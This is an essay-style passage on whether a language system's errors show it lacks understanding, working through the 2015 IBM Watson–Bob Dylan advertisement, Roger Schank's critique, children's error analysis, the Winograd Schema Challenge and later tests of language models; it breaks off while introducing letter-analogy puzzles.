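# What a Language System's Errors Show About Whether It Understands

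## The Watson and Dylan advertisement, and the argument drawn from it

In the error-analysis argument, critics point to a mistake, or a pattern of mistakes, by a computer system that works with language and conclude that the system does not understand what it reads or writes. They used the argument against commercial AI software in the 2010s and now use it against language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually then train these models further to answer questions.

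In this debate, "output" means what a system says or writes, as opposed to what happens inside it, just as a pupil's exam paper is distinct from the thinking behind it. A working definition of "understanding" is grasping what words are about well enough to draw the right conclusions in new cases. A driver who hears that the bridge is closed and takes another road has understood the warning. People disagree about whether understanding requires more than that.

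A quarrel from 2015 over a television advertisement contains most of the difficulties in a small space.

### What the advertisement showed

Watson was the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By 2015 IBM was selling a range of business software under the same name, and that October it ran a 30-second advertisement in which Watson, a voice coming from a laptop, talks with Bob Dylan. The agency Ogilvy & Mather made the advertisement, which first ran during *Monday Night Football* (Walsh, *Tangled up in Big Blue*, 2015). Aleteia's *With artificial intelligence the times they are a changin* (2015) printed the dialogue. The Watson character claims to have read all of Dylan's lyrics, at 800 million pages per second, and says his major themes are that time passes and love fades. "That sounds about right," Dylan answers. He suggests they write a song together, Watson starts scat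 singing, and Dylan walks out.

IBM meant the advertisement to make a serious point as well as a joke. Ann Rubin, the vice president in charge of its branded content, told Adweek that the campaign expressed "a point of view that IBM has". In text issued with the spot and reproduced by Open Culture, IBM promised that anything digital could become cognitive and "in a sense" think. Ogilvy went further in an advertising prize entry published by Cannes Lions (2016), writing that systems like Watson can understand, reason and learn from data they have not seen before.

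### Where the answer came from

IBM's data scientists did run Watson on 320 of Dylan's songs, according to the company's spokeswoman Laurie Friedman, whom Walsh quoted. They used personality analysis, a tone analyzer and keyword extraction. The Dylan commentator Markhorst counts more than 600 songs written by Dylan, so "all your lyrics" in the advertisement meant about half of them.

That year's tone analyzer worked largely word by word. It sorted words into categories such as anger or cheerfulness and reported how many fell into each. A reporter who tried it for Smithsonian magazine found that it marked the "missing" in "I'm missing you" as negative (*IBM's Tone Analyzer Could Save You From Sending That Awkward Email*). IBM did not announce until February 2016 that the tool was "moving from analyzing single words to analyzing entire sentences" (Gugliocciello, 2016, *IBM announces new and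 advanced Watson APIs on the cloud*).

For the personality analysis, IBM's researchers started with dictionaries in which psychologists had linked words to character traits, then added machine learning, according to Michigan Public's *I Asked A Computer To Be My Life Coach* (2015). *25 Tweets to Know You*, by Arnoux, Xu and colleagues at IBM Research (2017), described a newer method that turns each word into a list of numbers reflecting how people use it, then averages the lists. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, but averaging ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same result. Critics' description of Watson's text analysis as "counting words" was therefore rough but reasonably fair.

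None of this explains how the famous line came about. The tone analyzer returned scores and word counts, and the personality tool returned a chart of some 50 traits. Somebody had to turn such results into a sentence about time and love, and Friedman did not say who did it or how. People also wrote the conversation around the line. In a second prize entry, also published by Cannes Lions (2016), Ogilvy described the advertisements as "informed by" data, a much weaker claim than saying that Watson composed its part. The agency reported a different finding to the prize jury, that Dylan's persona had become more rebellious with age, but the advertisement did not mention it.

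A language model works differently from the Watson of 2015, which was a collection of separate services, more than 30 by early 2016. A slide in IBM's *STIMA Cognitive Creating Moments That Matter* lists keyword extraction, tone analysis and personality analysis separately, alongside face detection. Each service did one job, and people combined the results. IBM described the same division of labour in a later music project, where a team used one tool to find themes in lyrics and other texts and another to score the feelings around them. A language model is a single network that takes a request in ordinary English, interprets each word using the words around it, and composes the answer itself. Its training text also includes much of what people have written about the 1960s. For *On Bob Dylan*, Garg (2025) gave one such model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the lyrics of Dylan's studio albums from 1962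 to 2012 and asked it to identify links between ideas, including symbolic ones. The model labelled 3,306 links as literal and 5,646 as metaphorical, including building a ladder to the stars. This does not settle whether the model understands the lyrics, but a tally of words cannot draw that distinction, so critics can no longer dismiss today's systems by saying that they count words.

### Schank's reply

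Roger Schank was an AI researcher who had taught computer science and psychology at Yale and founded the Cognitive Science Society, according to the note on him in *Cognitive computing is not cognitive at all*, FinTech Futures' reprint of his reply to IBM. He had spent decades trying to get computers to work with the ideas behind sentences. He first published the reply on his blog on 19 November 2015, as *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*.

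Schank remembered Dylan from the 1960s as a protest singer and part of the anti-war movement. Ask anyone from that era who Dylan was, he wrote, and "no one will tell you" that his main theme was love fading. A machine would miss this because the songs seldom name their targets. "The Times They Are a-Changin'," for example, mentions neither Vietnam nor civil rights. Schank also gave an everyday example. If someone says that a friend is buying a lot of sleeping pills, a listener thinks of suicide and wants to hurry over, though nobody has used the word. People can make this inference because they know about the world.

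His reasoning, with the wording tidied, goes as follows.

1. Watson's answer to the question of what Dylan's songs are about was that time passes and love fades.
2. Anyone who understood the songs would have said protest.
3. Watson works by counting words and finding which ones occur together.
4. Counting words is not understanding, because what a text is about often depends on background knowledge that its words do not state.
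5. Therefore Watson does not understand Dylan's songs.

Schank treated two arguments with the same conclusion as one. The argument from the error combines the foolish answer (1) with the claim that nobody who understood would have given it (2), and needs no information about how Watson works. The argument from the mechanism combines the word counting (3) with the claim that such counting falls short of understanding (4), and needs no information about what Watson answered. Schank even used the error as a clue to the mechanism, since "love fades" struck him as just what "a dumb computer counting words" would come up with. His guess was decent, and IBM's own descriptions of its tools go a fair way towards confirming it, so we no longer need to infer the mechanism from the error.

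Schank had already made the argument from the mechanism alone. In *Bob Dylan, IBM, Watson and the lies surrounding massive text processing*, posted on 19 October 2015, he granted that Watson could discover how often Dylan says "love", but objected that finding statistical patterns in a text is not the same as understanding it. He did not complain there that the answer was wrong, and he did not mention protest.

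Changing the answer shows the same independence. Suppose that "war" and "battle" had topped the keyword list, and that the scriptwriters had therefore had Watson say that Dylan's great theme was protest. Watson would have given the answer Schank wanted, so the argument from the error would be gone, but the argument from the mechanism would remain, since a word count that happens to land on the right theme is still a word count. Ogilvy's unused finding about an increasingly rebellious Dylan was closer to that answer, and there is no reason to think it would have persuaded Schank.

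*key word analysis is not AI* (2015), a post of 30 November about the proverb "a pig with two masters will soon starve", makes clearer what he thought was missing. Someone who has never heard the proverb can work it out by asking who feeds the pig and seeing that each master may leave the job to the other. A keyword system can only look for texts in which "pig" and "starve" appear together. This shortcut is generally called pattern matching, which means answering a question from its resemblance to familiar text rather than from what it says. People do it too, as when a child sees "how many are left" in an arithmetic problem and subtracts without reading the rest.

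The argument from the mechanism requires the critic to know how the system works and to explain why working that way rules out understanding. For Watson, IBM's publicity supplied much of the necessary information. Nobody has a comparably short description of what goes on in a large neural network. The argument from the error seems to require only a transcript and a reader who can recognize the mistake, which probably explains much of its appeal. Gary Smith, an economist who writes about AI, repeated Schank's version approvingly in a Mind Matters (2019) interview. The blog entry *IBM and AI. An Abandonment of Watson?* (2021) records that Schank reissued the post in February 2021, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported IBM's retreat from Watson in health care.

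### What the argument from the error takes for granted

It rests on three premises, and each of them is open to question.

Schank said openly that Watson's answer was wrong, and many people would agree with him. Vanian (2015), for example, introduced Dylan to *Fortune* readers by his anti-establishment lyrics in *Bob Dylan gets tangled up in Big Blue*. Markhorst, however, thinks Watson's answer "really is about right", and in Garg's model love was among the most connected ideas in Dylan's songs from 1962 to 1986.

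The claim that someone who understood Dylan would not have given Watson's answer is separate from the claim that the answer was bad. People who understand a subject still give bad answers about it, sometimes because they are answering a different question. Schank imagined asking his contemporaries who Bob Dylan was, while IBM's data scientists, by Friedman's account, were looking for trends in 320 song texts. A person who knew all about Dylan and the anti-war movement might still name love and the passing of time if given a stack of lyrics and asked for the most common themes.

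One example in Schank's post is awkward for his argument. He mentions a man in his twenties who had never heard of Dylan and knew little about the 1960s, and adds that Watson knew little about them either. The man would presumably not have said "protest", but nobody would conclude that he could not understand English, or even that he could not understand the songs once he had been told about the period. Schank was right that background knowledge matters a lot. But not knowing some history is a much smaller defect than being unable to understand, and we cannot tell from a single wrong answer which of them caused it.

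The argument assumes that the answer reflects how the system works in general. Competence is what a system can do under good conditions, while performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A pianist who plays a sonata faultlessly at home has the competence to play it, even if her performance in a cold hall includes several wrong notes. To judge the whole system by one bad answer, a critic needs some reason to believe that the answer was typical and not the result of poor conditions.

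People at IBM and Ogilvy also stood between Watson's software and the Dylan line that appeared on screen. Schank knew this. In October he wrote that IBM had "concocted" the conversation. The following January, in *IBM is at it again; more lies about Watson and AI* (2016), he criticized another Watson commercial, this time with a schoolteacher, calling it a "fictional conversation" and pointing at "the people who wrote the commercial". The scripting doesn't weaken his complaint about IBM's marketing. But a line that an advertising agency picked and polished is very little evidence of what Watson could do, so his case on that question has to rest almost entirely on the argument from the mechanism.

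### Four positions on what outputs can show

The dispute outlived the product. Those who argue about language models today disagree about how far anyone can reason from a system's answers to its understanding, and most of them hold some version of one of these positions:

- A telling error exposes a lack of understanding, because some mistakes are so basic that nobody who grasped the subject could make them.
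- An error can hide an ability, because a system that is able to do a task may still fail it when the question, the format or the occasion gets in the way.
- Machines misunderstand in ways people do not, so a test that works well on people may mislead when a machine takes it, whether the machine passes or fails.
- Outputs alone cannot settle the matter, because very different inner workings can produce the same answers, right or wrong.

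## The case that a telling error exposes a lack of understanding

Some mistakes are hard to reconcile with any understanding of the subject. If a pupil writes that Napoleon telephoned his generals, her teacher can conclude from that mistake alone that she has little idea when he lived. Defenders of the error-analysis argument think that language systems make mistakes of this kind about the meaning of ordinary sentences. They add that when a system repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, an observer can work out the procedure behind its answers, and that this procedure is often a shortcut.

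Teachers reason like this about people every day. The idea about repeated mistakes also has decades of research on children behind it.

### What children's errors reveal

Adults often make mistakes in their own language because they are tired, upset or have lost track of what they were saying, and they usually notice and correct themselves. Corder (1967), in *The Significance of Learner's Errors*, argued that systematic errors are a guide to what a speaker knows, but that these slips are not, because they are matters of performance rather than competence. If a learner makes the same error whenever a certain construction comes up, an observer can work out the rules the learner is using, even though they are not yet the right ones. Corder admitted that telling slips from systematic errors is hard and requires a much closer study of errors than they usually get.

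He reprinted a conversation in which a mother asks whether Billy had his egg cut up for him at breakfast. "I showeds him," the child answers, then "I showed him", then "I seed him". The mother supplies "saw", and the child repeats it. No adult says "seed" for "saw", so the child must have made it himself by adding the usual ending to a verb. Had he said "I saw him" straight away, nobody could have told whether he knew how to form a past tense or was repeating a sentence he had heard.

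The more familiar error "goed" is also better evidence of a child's knowledge than the correct form would have been. She might simply have memorized "went", but "goed" shows that she has worked out a rule of English and lacks only the exception.

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton applied this way of thinking to arithmetic, in work best known from a 1978 article. Suppose a pupil works out 52 − 17 as 45 instead of 35. She may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, regardless of which is on top, so that 7 − 2 gives 5 and 5 − 1 gives 4. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, called this sort of faulty procedure a "bug". A pupil with this bug would answer 14222 to 15300 − 9522. The bug explains this answer, which would otherwise look like nonsense.

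One wrong answer is seldom enough to identify a bug, though. A pupil who borrows a ten properly but forgets to take it off the tens column also gets 45 for 52 − 17, since 12 − 7 is 5 and 5 − 1 is 4. Both pupils will get 58 − 13 right, because it needs no borrowing. To tell which bug a pupil has, a teacher has to find a problem on which the two procedures give different answers.

| Problem | Correct answer | Always takes smaller digit from larger | Borrows but leaves the tens unchanged |
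|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 13 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| 94 − 36 | 58 | 62 | 68 |

Experienced teachers also misdiagnose errors. Brown and colleagues built a game in which players had to diagnose a simulated pupil, and they published a session played by a team of teachers. The pupil's first answer was 17 + 5 = 13. After two more sums, the team said it had found the bug. They thought that when a column came to more than 9, the pupil added the two digits of the total together, so that 12 became 3. This rule explains 13, but on the next test the pupil gave 15 for 21 + 39, and later 21 for 51 + 1707. Those answers make sense if the pupil was adding up every digit in the sum, whatever its column.

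In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) would not say that a child had a bug unless the bug reproduced the child's answers on a whole test, digit for digit. By then their group had run several thousand tests through its diagnostic programs and found that nearly all the systematic errors were small departures from the correct method. In their theory, a child who reaches a step she has forgotten or never learned improvises to get past it.

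A bug usually comes with a good deal of knowledge. The pupil who gets 62 for 94 − 36 knows her subtraction facts and knows to work in columns. Brown and colleagues studied a boy whose teacher had thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other. He correctly turned a word problem about a family's car journey into 2975 + 1828, but got 3191. His teacher saw only the answer and wrongly inferred from this error that he had trouble with word problems as well.

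The method also leaves many errors unexplained. Richard Young and Tim O'Shea studied more than 1,500 subtraction problems done by ten-year-olds, and their model in *Errors in Children's Subtraction* accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that did not come from misremembered number facts. Orey and Burton (1992) reported in *The Trouble With Error Patterns* that diagnostic programs could not diagnose about half of the children analysed. Some of the remaining errors were presumably slips. Language is a larger skill than subtraction and does not have a known correct method.

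### "Membled" and "Toronto"

The best-known use of this method on a machine also concerned past tenses. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network on several hundred English verbs and their past forms without programming any rule into it. Partway through training, it produced forms like the child's "goed", which they took as a sign that a network could learn as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique that drew on the network's stranger errors, such as "membled" for the past tense of "mail".

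A child new to the verb "mail" will say "mailed". Even when she wrongly applies the rule, as in "goed", she keeps the verb whole and puts the ending after it. The network linked sound patterns in the verb to sound patterns in the past tense, and nothing in its design kept the verb whole. Pinker and Prince took the network's "membled" for "mailed" as a sign that it had not learned the rule at all. This was a strong use of the error-analysis argument because they could say which procedure would yield such an error and could find that procedure inside the network.

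But that argument was about a particular network. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell retried the task with a newer network design and reported that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms did not apply to it. Anyone who had concluded from "membled" that neural networks could not learn the English past tense would have been wrong.

Watson made the most famous machine error of the next generation. In its 2011 *Jeopardy!* match, a clue in the category "U.S. Cities" described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second-largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", and the five question marks indicated a substantial lack of confidence.

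Watson's answer looks like the same kind of error as Napoleon's telephone, since anybody who understands the words "U.S. Cities" will rule out Toronto. David Ferrucci, who led the Watson project, explained in Silicon UK's *Lessons Learnt As IBM's Watson Wins At Jeopardy* that category names on the show only weakly suggest the answer, so Watson gave them little weight. He added that several towns in the United States are called Toronto, and that the Canadian one has a baseball team in the American League. Chicago was second on Watson's list.

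According to The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?*, by a writer who had worked with the IBM researchers, the team at first used the category to filter out answers, which would have eliminated Toronto. The team switched the filter off because so many categories are jokes or puns that Watson got more answers right without it.

IBM also pointed to Watson's low confidence in its answer. Stephen Baker, quoted by Mind Matters, put that confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, while Silicon UK reported about 30%. Baker wrote that Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue at that level, but the final round requires every contestant to answer. Ferrucci was also pleased that Watson had bet only $947.

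The confidence score is a fair point in Watson's favour, because a system that marks its answer as a guess has made a smaller mistake than one that asserts it. The $947 wager is a weaker one, because it cannot show that Watson doubted Toronto. As IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* explains, contestants bet when they have seen only the category. Watson then led its nearest rival by $36,681 to $5,400, so it had good reason to bet little whatever the clue was.

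The critics were partly right. A person who understands "U.S. Cities" can tell that this category is meant literally and that a punning one is not. Watson treated both kinds of category the same way, and Ferrucci conceded that the system had not deeply understood the clue. Its error, like a subtraction bug, came from a procedure that worked most of the time. But several procedures could have produced the answer "Toronto", so the engineers had to explain which one Watson used.

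### Gary Smith and the pronoun test

Gary Smith, the economist who had repeated Schank's criticism of Watson, explained the same answer differently. In Mind Matters' *Why an AI pioneer thinks Watson is a “fraud”*, he said that Watson had apparently been confused about what "it" referred to in the airport clue. Ferrucci's explanation involved the category, not the pronoun. Like the team of teachers, Smith seems to have settled on the first bug that fitted the answer.

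His wider argument doesn't depend on the Toronto example, however. If someone says that he can't chop down a tree with an axe "because it is too small", a listener knows that "it" is the axe, because small axes don't bring down big trees. Replacing "small" with "thick" makes "it" refer to the tree, although the grammar stays the same. Getting both versions right seems to require knowing something about axes and trees.

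In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, who had devised an early example. Each question offers two candidates for the pronoun, so a system that guesses will get about half right. The test's designers tried to leave out questions that a system could answer from word associations alone. Smith reported in 2019 that computers were scoring about 50%, against a target of 90%. He said they did no better than guessing "because they really do not understand what words mean."

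This is about the strongest form of the error-analysis argument. It rests on a set of questions rather than a single error, the questions are easy for people, and the paired sentences rule out some simple explanations of success. Smith reasonably concluded that the systems that scored 50% could not work out what the pronouns referred to.

By the end of 2019, several language models had scored above 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge after further training on problems of the same type. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped Levesque develop the challenge, reviewed its history with three colleagues in a 2022 paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They accepted that the models had beaten the test but did not accept that this meant the models had acquired common sense. They treated the episode partly as a lesson in how hard it is to find a single task that can stand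 in for intelligence.

They may well be right, but their conclusion is awkward for Smith's argument. He explained the 50% by saying that computers don't know what words mean. If that is why they failed, then a score of 90% ought to count as some evidence that the newer ones do know. A critic can answer that the newer models found a way to get the right answers without understanding. But then the low score added little to the argument, since a high one would not have changed the critic's mind.

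Smith compares computers to Nigel Richards, who won the French-language Scrabble championship twice without understanding the words he spelled. Smith thinks computers handle all language this way, but this argument is based on how computers work rather than on the errors they make.

### A test of who did what to whom

Critics have since built tests with no pronouns to resolve. Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, later revised to cover newer models, used short passages about named people. In one, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Others involve five people and verbs such as "hug" and "kiss". Half of the 40 questions had the answer yes and half had the answer no. The researchers used common verbs and avoided negation to keep the questions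 easy.

Seven models answered the questions between December 2023 and February 2024: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Bard, Gemini, Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three more times with an instruction to use one word. For comparison, 400 native speakers of English each answered 20 of the questions three times, half of them with the one-word instruction.

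Guessing would get 50% right, and the seven models together did not do reliably better. ChatGPT-4 got 83% right, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66% each, and the other four were at or below chance. People did far better. The coefficients in the paper's statistical analysis imply that a typical person gets a typical question right about 96% of the time.

The researchers also checked whether answers stayed the same, counting a question as stable if all three replies agreed. Falcon was stable on 83% of questions and Bard on 66%, while the same analysis implies about 91% for a typical person.

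Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models lack a real understanding of language. They acknowledge that people also make mistakes, but say that human mistakes have explanations. A reader's memory may be overloaded or her attention may wander, and she can correct the mistake on reflection. Some people may also take "kiss" to mean that both parties kissed. The researchers see "no analogous straightforward explanation" for the models' systematic errors.

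They think the errors also differ in kind. They showed GPT-3, an older model, a tangled but grammatical sentence about a patient, a nurse and a clinic that had hired her. It rejected the sentence and offered a correction in which the nurse hires the patient. In *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023) describe ChatGPT reading "breakfast with dirty socks" as a breakfast at which somebody eats the socks. They say no typical speaker would make that mistake.

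The gap between 83% and 96% on questions this simple is real evidence about those models, and the gap for the other six is much larger. It is less certain that these gaps show a lack of understanding.

The study treats wavering and consistent error as signs of the same defect, but Corder's standard distinguishes them. A pupil who gives three different kinds of answer to one question has no bug that anyone can identify, and her wrong answers look like slips. Gemini comes closer to having an identifiable bug, because it gave the same answer all three times on 80% of the questions, and many of those consistent answers were wrong.

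A chatbot's answers to the same question can also vary because it usually picks each word partly at random from a list of likely candidates. This randomness explains the variation, but not why the wrong word was a likely candidate.

The models also did much better when asked for one word. The paper's coefficients imply a rise from about 44% to about 69%, while people did equally well either way. The passages were identical, so some of the models' trouble must have arisen after they had read them. Part of the rise probably comes from the scoring, since in the one-word condition the researchers counted only the first relevant thing a model wrote and ignored any confusion that followed. Those who think that errors can hide abilities put a lot of weight on effects like this one.

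The claim that no human being would make these errors may be true of the socks, but here it rests on the linguists' sense of what people would do. Brown and VanLehn wanted stronger grounds for such claims about subtraction. They looked for a theory that would generate every bug found in children and no "star-bugs", their term for procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agreed no child would ever have them. Nobody has a theory of that sort for misreading sentences. And even on the 40 easy questions, only 51 of the 400 people got everything right.

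### From one system to all of them

Schank's example of the friend buying sleeping pills was a prediction. In *The fraudulent claims made by IBM about Watson and AI*, he asked whether Watson would pick up the hint and answered "Of course not," but he did not report trying the example on Watson.

Schank's prediction was surely right about the Watson of 2015. But a current chatbot given his sentence will usually raise the risk of suicide and urge the user to contact the friend, which is the answer Schank said a machine would not give. This is weak evidence of understanding, because sleeping pills and suicide often appear together in text, and a system could connect them by pattern matching.

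More recently, chatbots have failed to respond appropriately to less familiar hints. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues tested several with a message from someone who had just lost a job and wanted to know about tall bridges in New York. Some of the chatbots expressed sympathy about the job and named a bridge. This is the failure Schank had in mind, and it is dangerous because such a person may be suicidal. It is hard to tell from the reply whether the chatbots missed the hint or detected it and answered the literal question anyway.

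Schank later drew up ten questions that, he wrote, any person could easily answer and "no computer can answer well". *Addressing the AI Hype* reprints them, along with his remark that he would not say that no computer ever will. In one, you invite a friend to dinner and he tells you he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat, and will he use a knife and fork? Schank thought a machine would fail because the question leaves out the everyday knowledge that people eat what they order and usually eat pizza with their hands.

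One machine that answers the pizza question well is enough to refute a claim about every computer, but one that fails shows only its own limits, unless there is some reason to expect the others to fail for the same cause. Schank had such a reason when he was discussing systems that count words, since what one of them misses the others will probably miss too. That reason does not apply to language models, so his examples have to be tested on them directly.

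Dentella and colleagues also suggest a common cause, which is that language models as a class lack an operation for combining the meanings of words according to grammar. If so, all seven models should have struggled with questions about who deceived whom, but ChatGPT-4 got 83% of them right while Bard scored below chance. The researchers expected this objection and answered that even ChatGPT-4 fell short of the 51 people with perfect scores. But the other 349 people also fell short, and nobody would say that they lack the operation.

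The claim about the whole class could still be true, since ChatGPT-4 may have learned only a better set of shortcuts. To show this, a defender of the claim would have to predict which sentences the shortcuts get wrong, as a teacher can with 94 − 36, and then find the same wrong answers in one model after another.

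## The case that an error can hide an ability

People often fail at things they are able to do, like a student who knows her subject but panics in the exam. Several philosophers and psychologists think that critics of AI forget this when they judge a machine's errors. They argue that a critic must rule out other causes of a failure before concluding that the machine lacks the ability, but they do not claim that machines understand.

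*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses research on babies to argue that an error can hide an ability. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about what will happen to them, so an observer might decide that they know nothing about gravity. But babies also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists devised a test that requires only looking. Babies watched puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in the air, and they stared longer at the floating one, as if it surprised them.

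Firestone complained that researchers seldom take this trouble with machines. He wrote mainly about programs that label pictures, though he also listed Watson's answer "Toronto" among the errors that make machines look foolish. One picture-labelling program called a meaningless pattern of grey bars a crossword puzzle. It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, which didn't include "grey bars". Firestone and a colleague showed people such pictures and made them choose from a few of the same labels. The people chose the program's label more often than chance would predict.

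Researchers routinely make such allowances for people. *H-ARC* (2024) reports how well people solve a set of visual puzzles often used to test AI, and warns that the averages show only what a paid internet worker "will typically do at the given pay rate". Different pay or more time pressure might have changed the scores. With language models, however, researchers often warn that a good score may not reflect a real ability but seldom that a bad score may hide one, according to the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024). They attribute this to a reasonable wish not to credit machines with human qualities too easily, but reply that one bias does not correct another.

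The comparison can also go wrong when people's abilities are overestimated. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of what people can do. In some studies of apes, experimenters tested children on the lap of someone they knew, but tested chimpanzees with strangers behind a plastic screen. Anyone who assumes that human intelligence works equally well in all conditions will overlook this difference. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* gives the example of bending a wire into a hook, which scientists had assumed was simple for people until tests showed it was surprisingly hard.

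Buckner left language for a separate treatment but said that the same biases appear there. Dentella and colleagues gave a fair example when they criticized ChatGPT-4 for doing worse than the people who had perfect scores.

### Knowing which sentence is right and saying so

An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a written history exam requires legible handwriting. Auxiliary demands are the first cause of misleading failure that Millière and Rathkopf describe, with an example from grammar.

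To predict what comes next, a language model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability. A researcher can multiply these probabilities to get the probability of a whole sentence:

P(every child has studied) = P(every) × P(child | every) × P(has | every child) × P(studied | every child has)

The vertical bar means "given that these words came before". The ungrammatical "every child have studied" begins with the same two words, so the first two factors are the same and the comparison depends on the rest. A model that has learned from its training text that "every child" takes a singular verb will give "has" a much higher probability than "have" at that point, so the grammatical sentence will normally have the higher probability overall.

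The researcher can instead show the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask which is better English. The model still predicts the next word, but now it does so after reading the whole question, and the candidates are "1" and "2". To answer correctly, it must also have learned to compare the two sentences and connect the better one with its number. Its training doesn't guarantee that the two results will match, so the same model can rate "has" as far more likely than "have" in running text and still pick the wrong number. Similarly, a small child who always says "has" in the right place may not be able to tell someone which of two sentences is better English.

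Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tried both methods on six models, three of them from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. They used 735 pairs of sentences to test grammar and another 395 to test whether a model found plausible events more likely than implausible ones, such as an archer releasing an arrow rather than an interview. With a few exceptions, comparing probabilities directly gave the best scores. The two methods also agreed less the further a task was from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar. One of the studies they had in mind was by Dentella and colleagues, who asked GPT-3 to judge unusual sentences.

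These models were small by today's standards, and Hu and Levy gave them no examples of how to answer. In a 2024 follow-up, Hu and Michael Frank found that such extra demands hurt the performance of smaller models more than that of larger ones, so the gap probably matters less now. The gap is also hard for outsiders to check. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any word in one of its models.

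The excuse also applies only to questions about sentences. When the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy, the test measures the ability to draw that conclusion from the passage, so a model that cannot draw it has failed at the ability being tested.

### Too little computation, and interference

A student who cannot multiply 47 by 36 in her head may manage it with pen and paper. Language models have a similar limitation. A model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computing before its first word, and Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that this is too little for many problems with a long series of steps. If the model first writes out its working, called "chain of thought", it can build on the intermediate results. Developers now train reasoning models to do this at length, and the same model can solve a problem it previously failed when it has room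 for more working.

Writing out its working might help a model by reminding it of something, as well as by giving it more computation. To separate the two, Millière and Rathkopf turn to an experimental model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues that repeats a stretch of internal computation before each word and writes nothing down. One test sentence, similar to the axe and tree puzzle, describes somebody who is making lamps from glow sticks and jars but has to get larger jars "because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The sentence and the model's stored knowledge stayed the same. One item with two possible answers is weak evidence, since a guess would be right half the time, but Geiping and colleagues also found that scores on whole sets of reasoning problems rose with the number of repetitions.

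The remaining cause is interference between two mechanisms in the same system. A bilingual child may stumble over an English word because the Spanish one comes to mind first. Neel Nanda and colleagues found something comparable in a small network they had trained on clock arithmetic, in which nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorized the sums in its training set. It then developed a general method, but the memorized answers kept interfering with it, and the network did well on new sums only after further training removed them. Until then, an examiner who saw only its answers would have concluded that it had no general method.

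Nanda and colleagues could tell that the network's errors hid an ability because they had examined its internal workings. The network was tiny and did one kind of sum, so it is unclear how many of a chatbot's errors hide an ability in the same way.

### Nested sentences

A dispute about grammar shows how much test conditions can matter. A sentence that begins "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are" has one clause inside another, and the reader must match "holds" with "the man" and "are" with "the keys". Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition regard the ability to nest clauses like this as a hallmark of human language.

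Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested whether transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, could do the matching. Without the words "near the cabinet", the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 chose the right inner verb almost every time, but with them it chose the wrong verb more often than the right one. People had done better in an earlier study with Italian sentences. The researchers concluded that such models have a basic limitation. They had titled the first version of their paper *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021).

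A system that does worse than a coin toss is making a systematic error, like a pupil who follows a faulty rule for subtraction, so its mistakes seem to be excellent material for an error-analysis argument.

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice sentences and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. When he put several example sentences before each test item, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model did as well as the people or better, and it also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tried on the people. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, adds that Lampinen re-examined the human results and found that people were close to chance the first few times they met the hardest structures, even after their training.

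Lampinen changed the model as well as the conditions, and Chinchilla is far larger than GPT-2. But size alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the even larger GPT-3 also failed to beat chance on the hardest sentences without examples, as Millière notes. The examples probably didn't teach Chinchilla the skill either, since a handful of sentences can hardly teach anybody English grammar. They may well show which part of the grammar a task calls for, and the practice sentences presumably did the same for the people.

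The claim that Transformers cannot handle such sentences has therefore not held up. GPT-2 and GPT-3 did get them wrong when given no preparation, which might matter a good deal to someone deciding whether to rely on those models. But it is poor evidence that the models differ from people, who also had trouble at first.

### The shuffled alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several kinds of analogy puzzle. In one kind, ABC changes to ABE and the solver has to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ.

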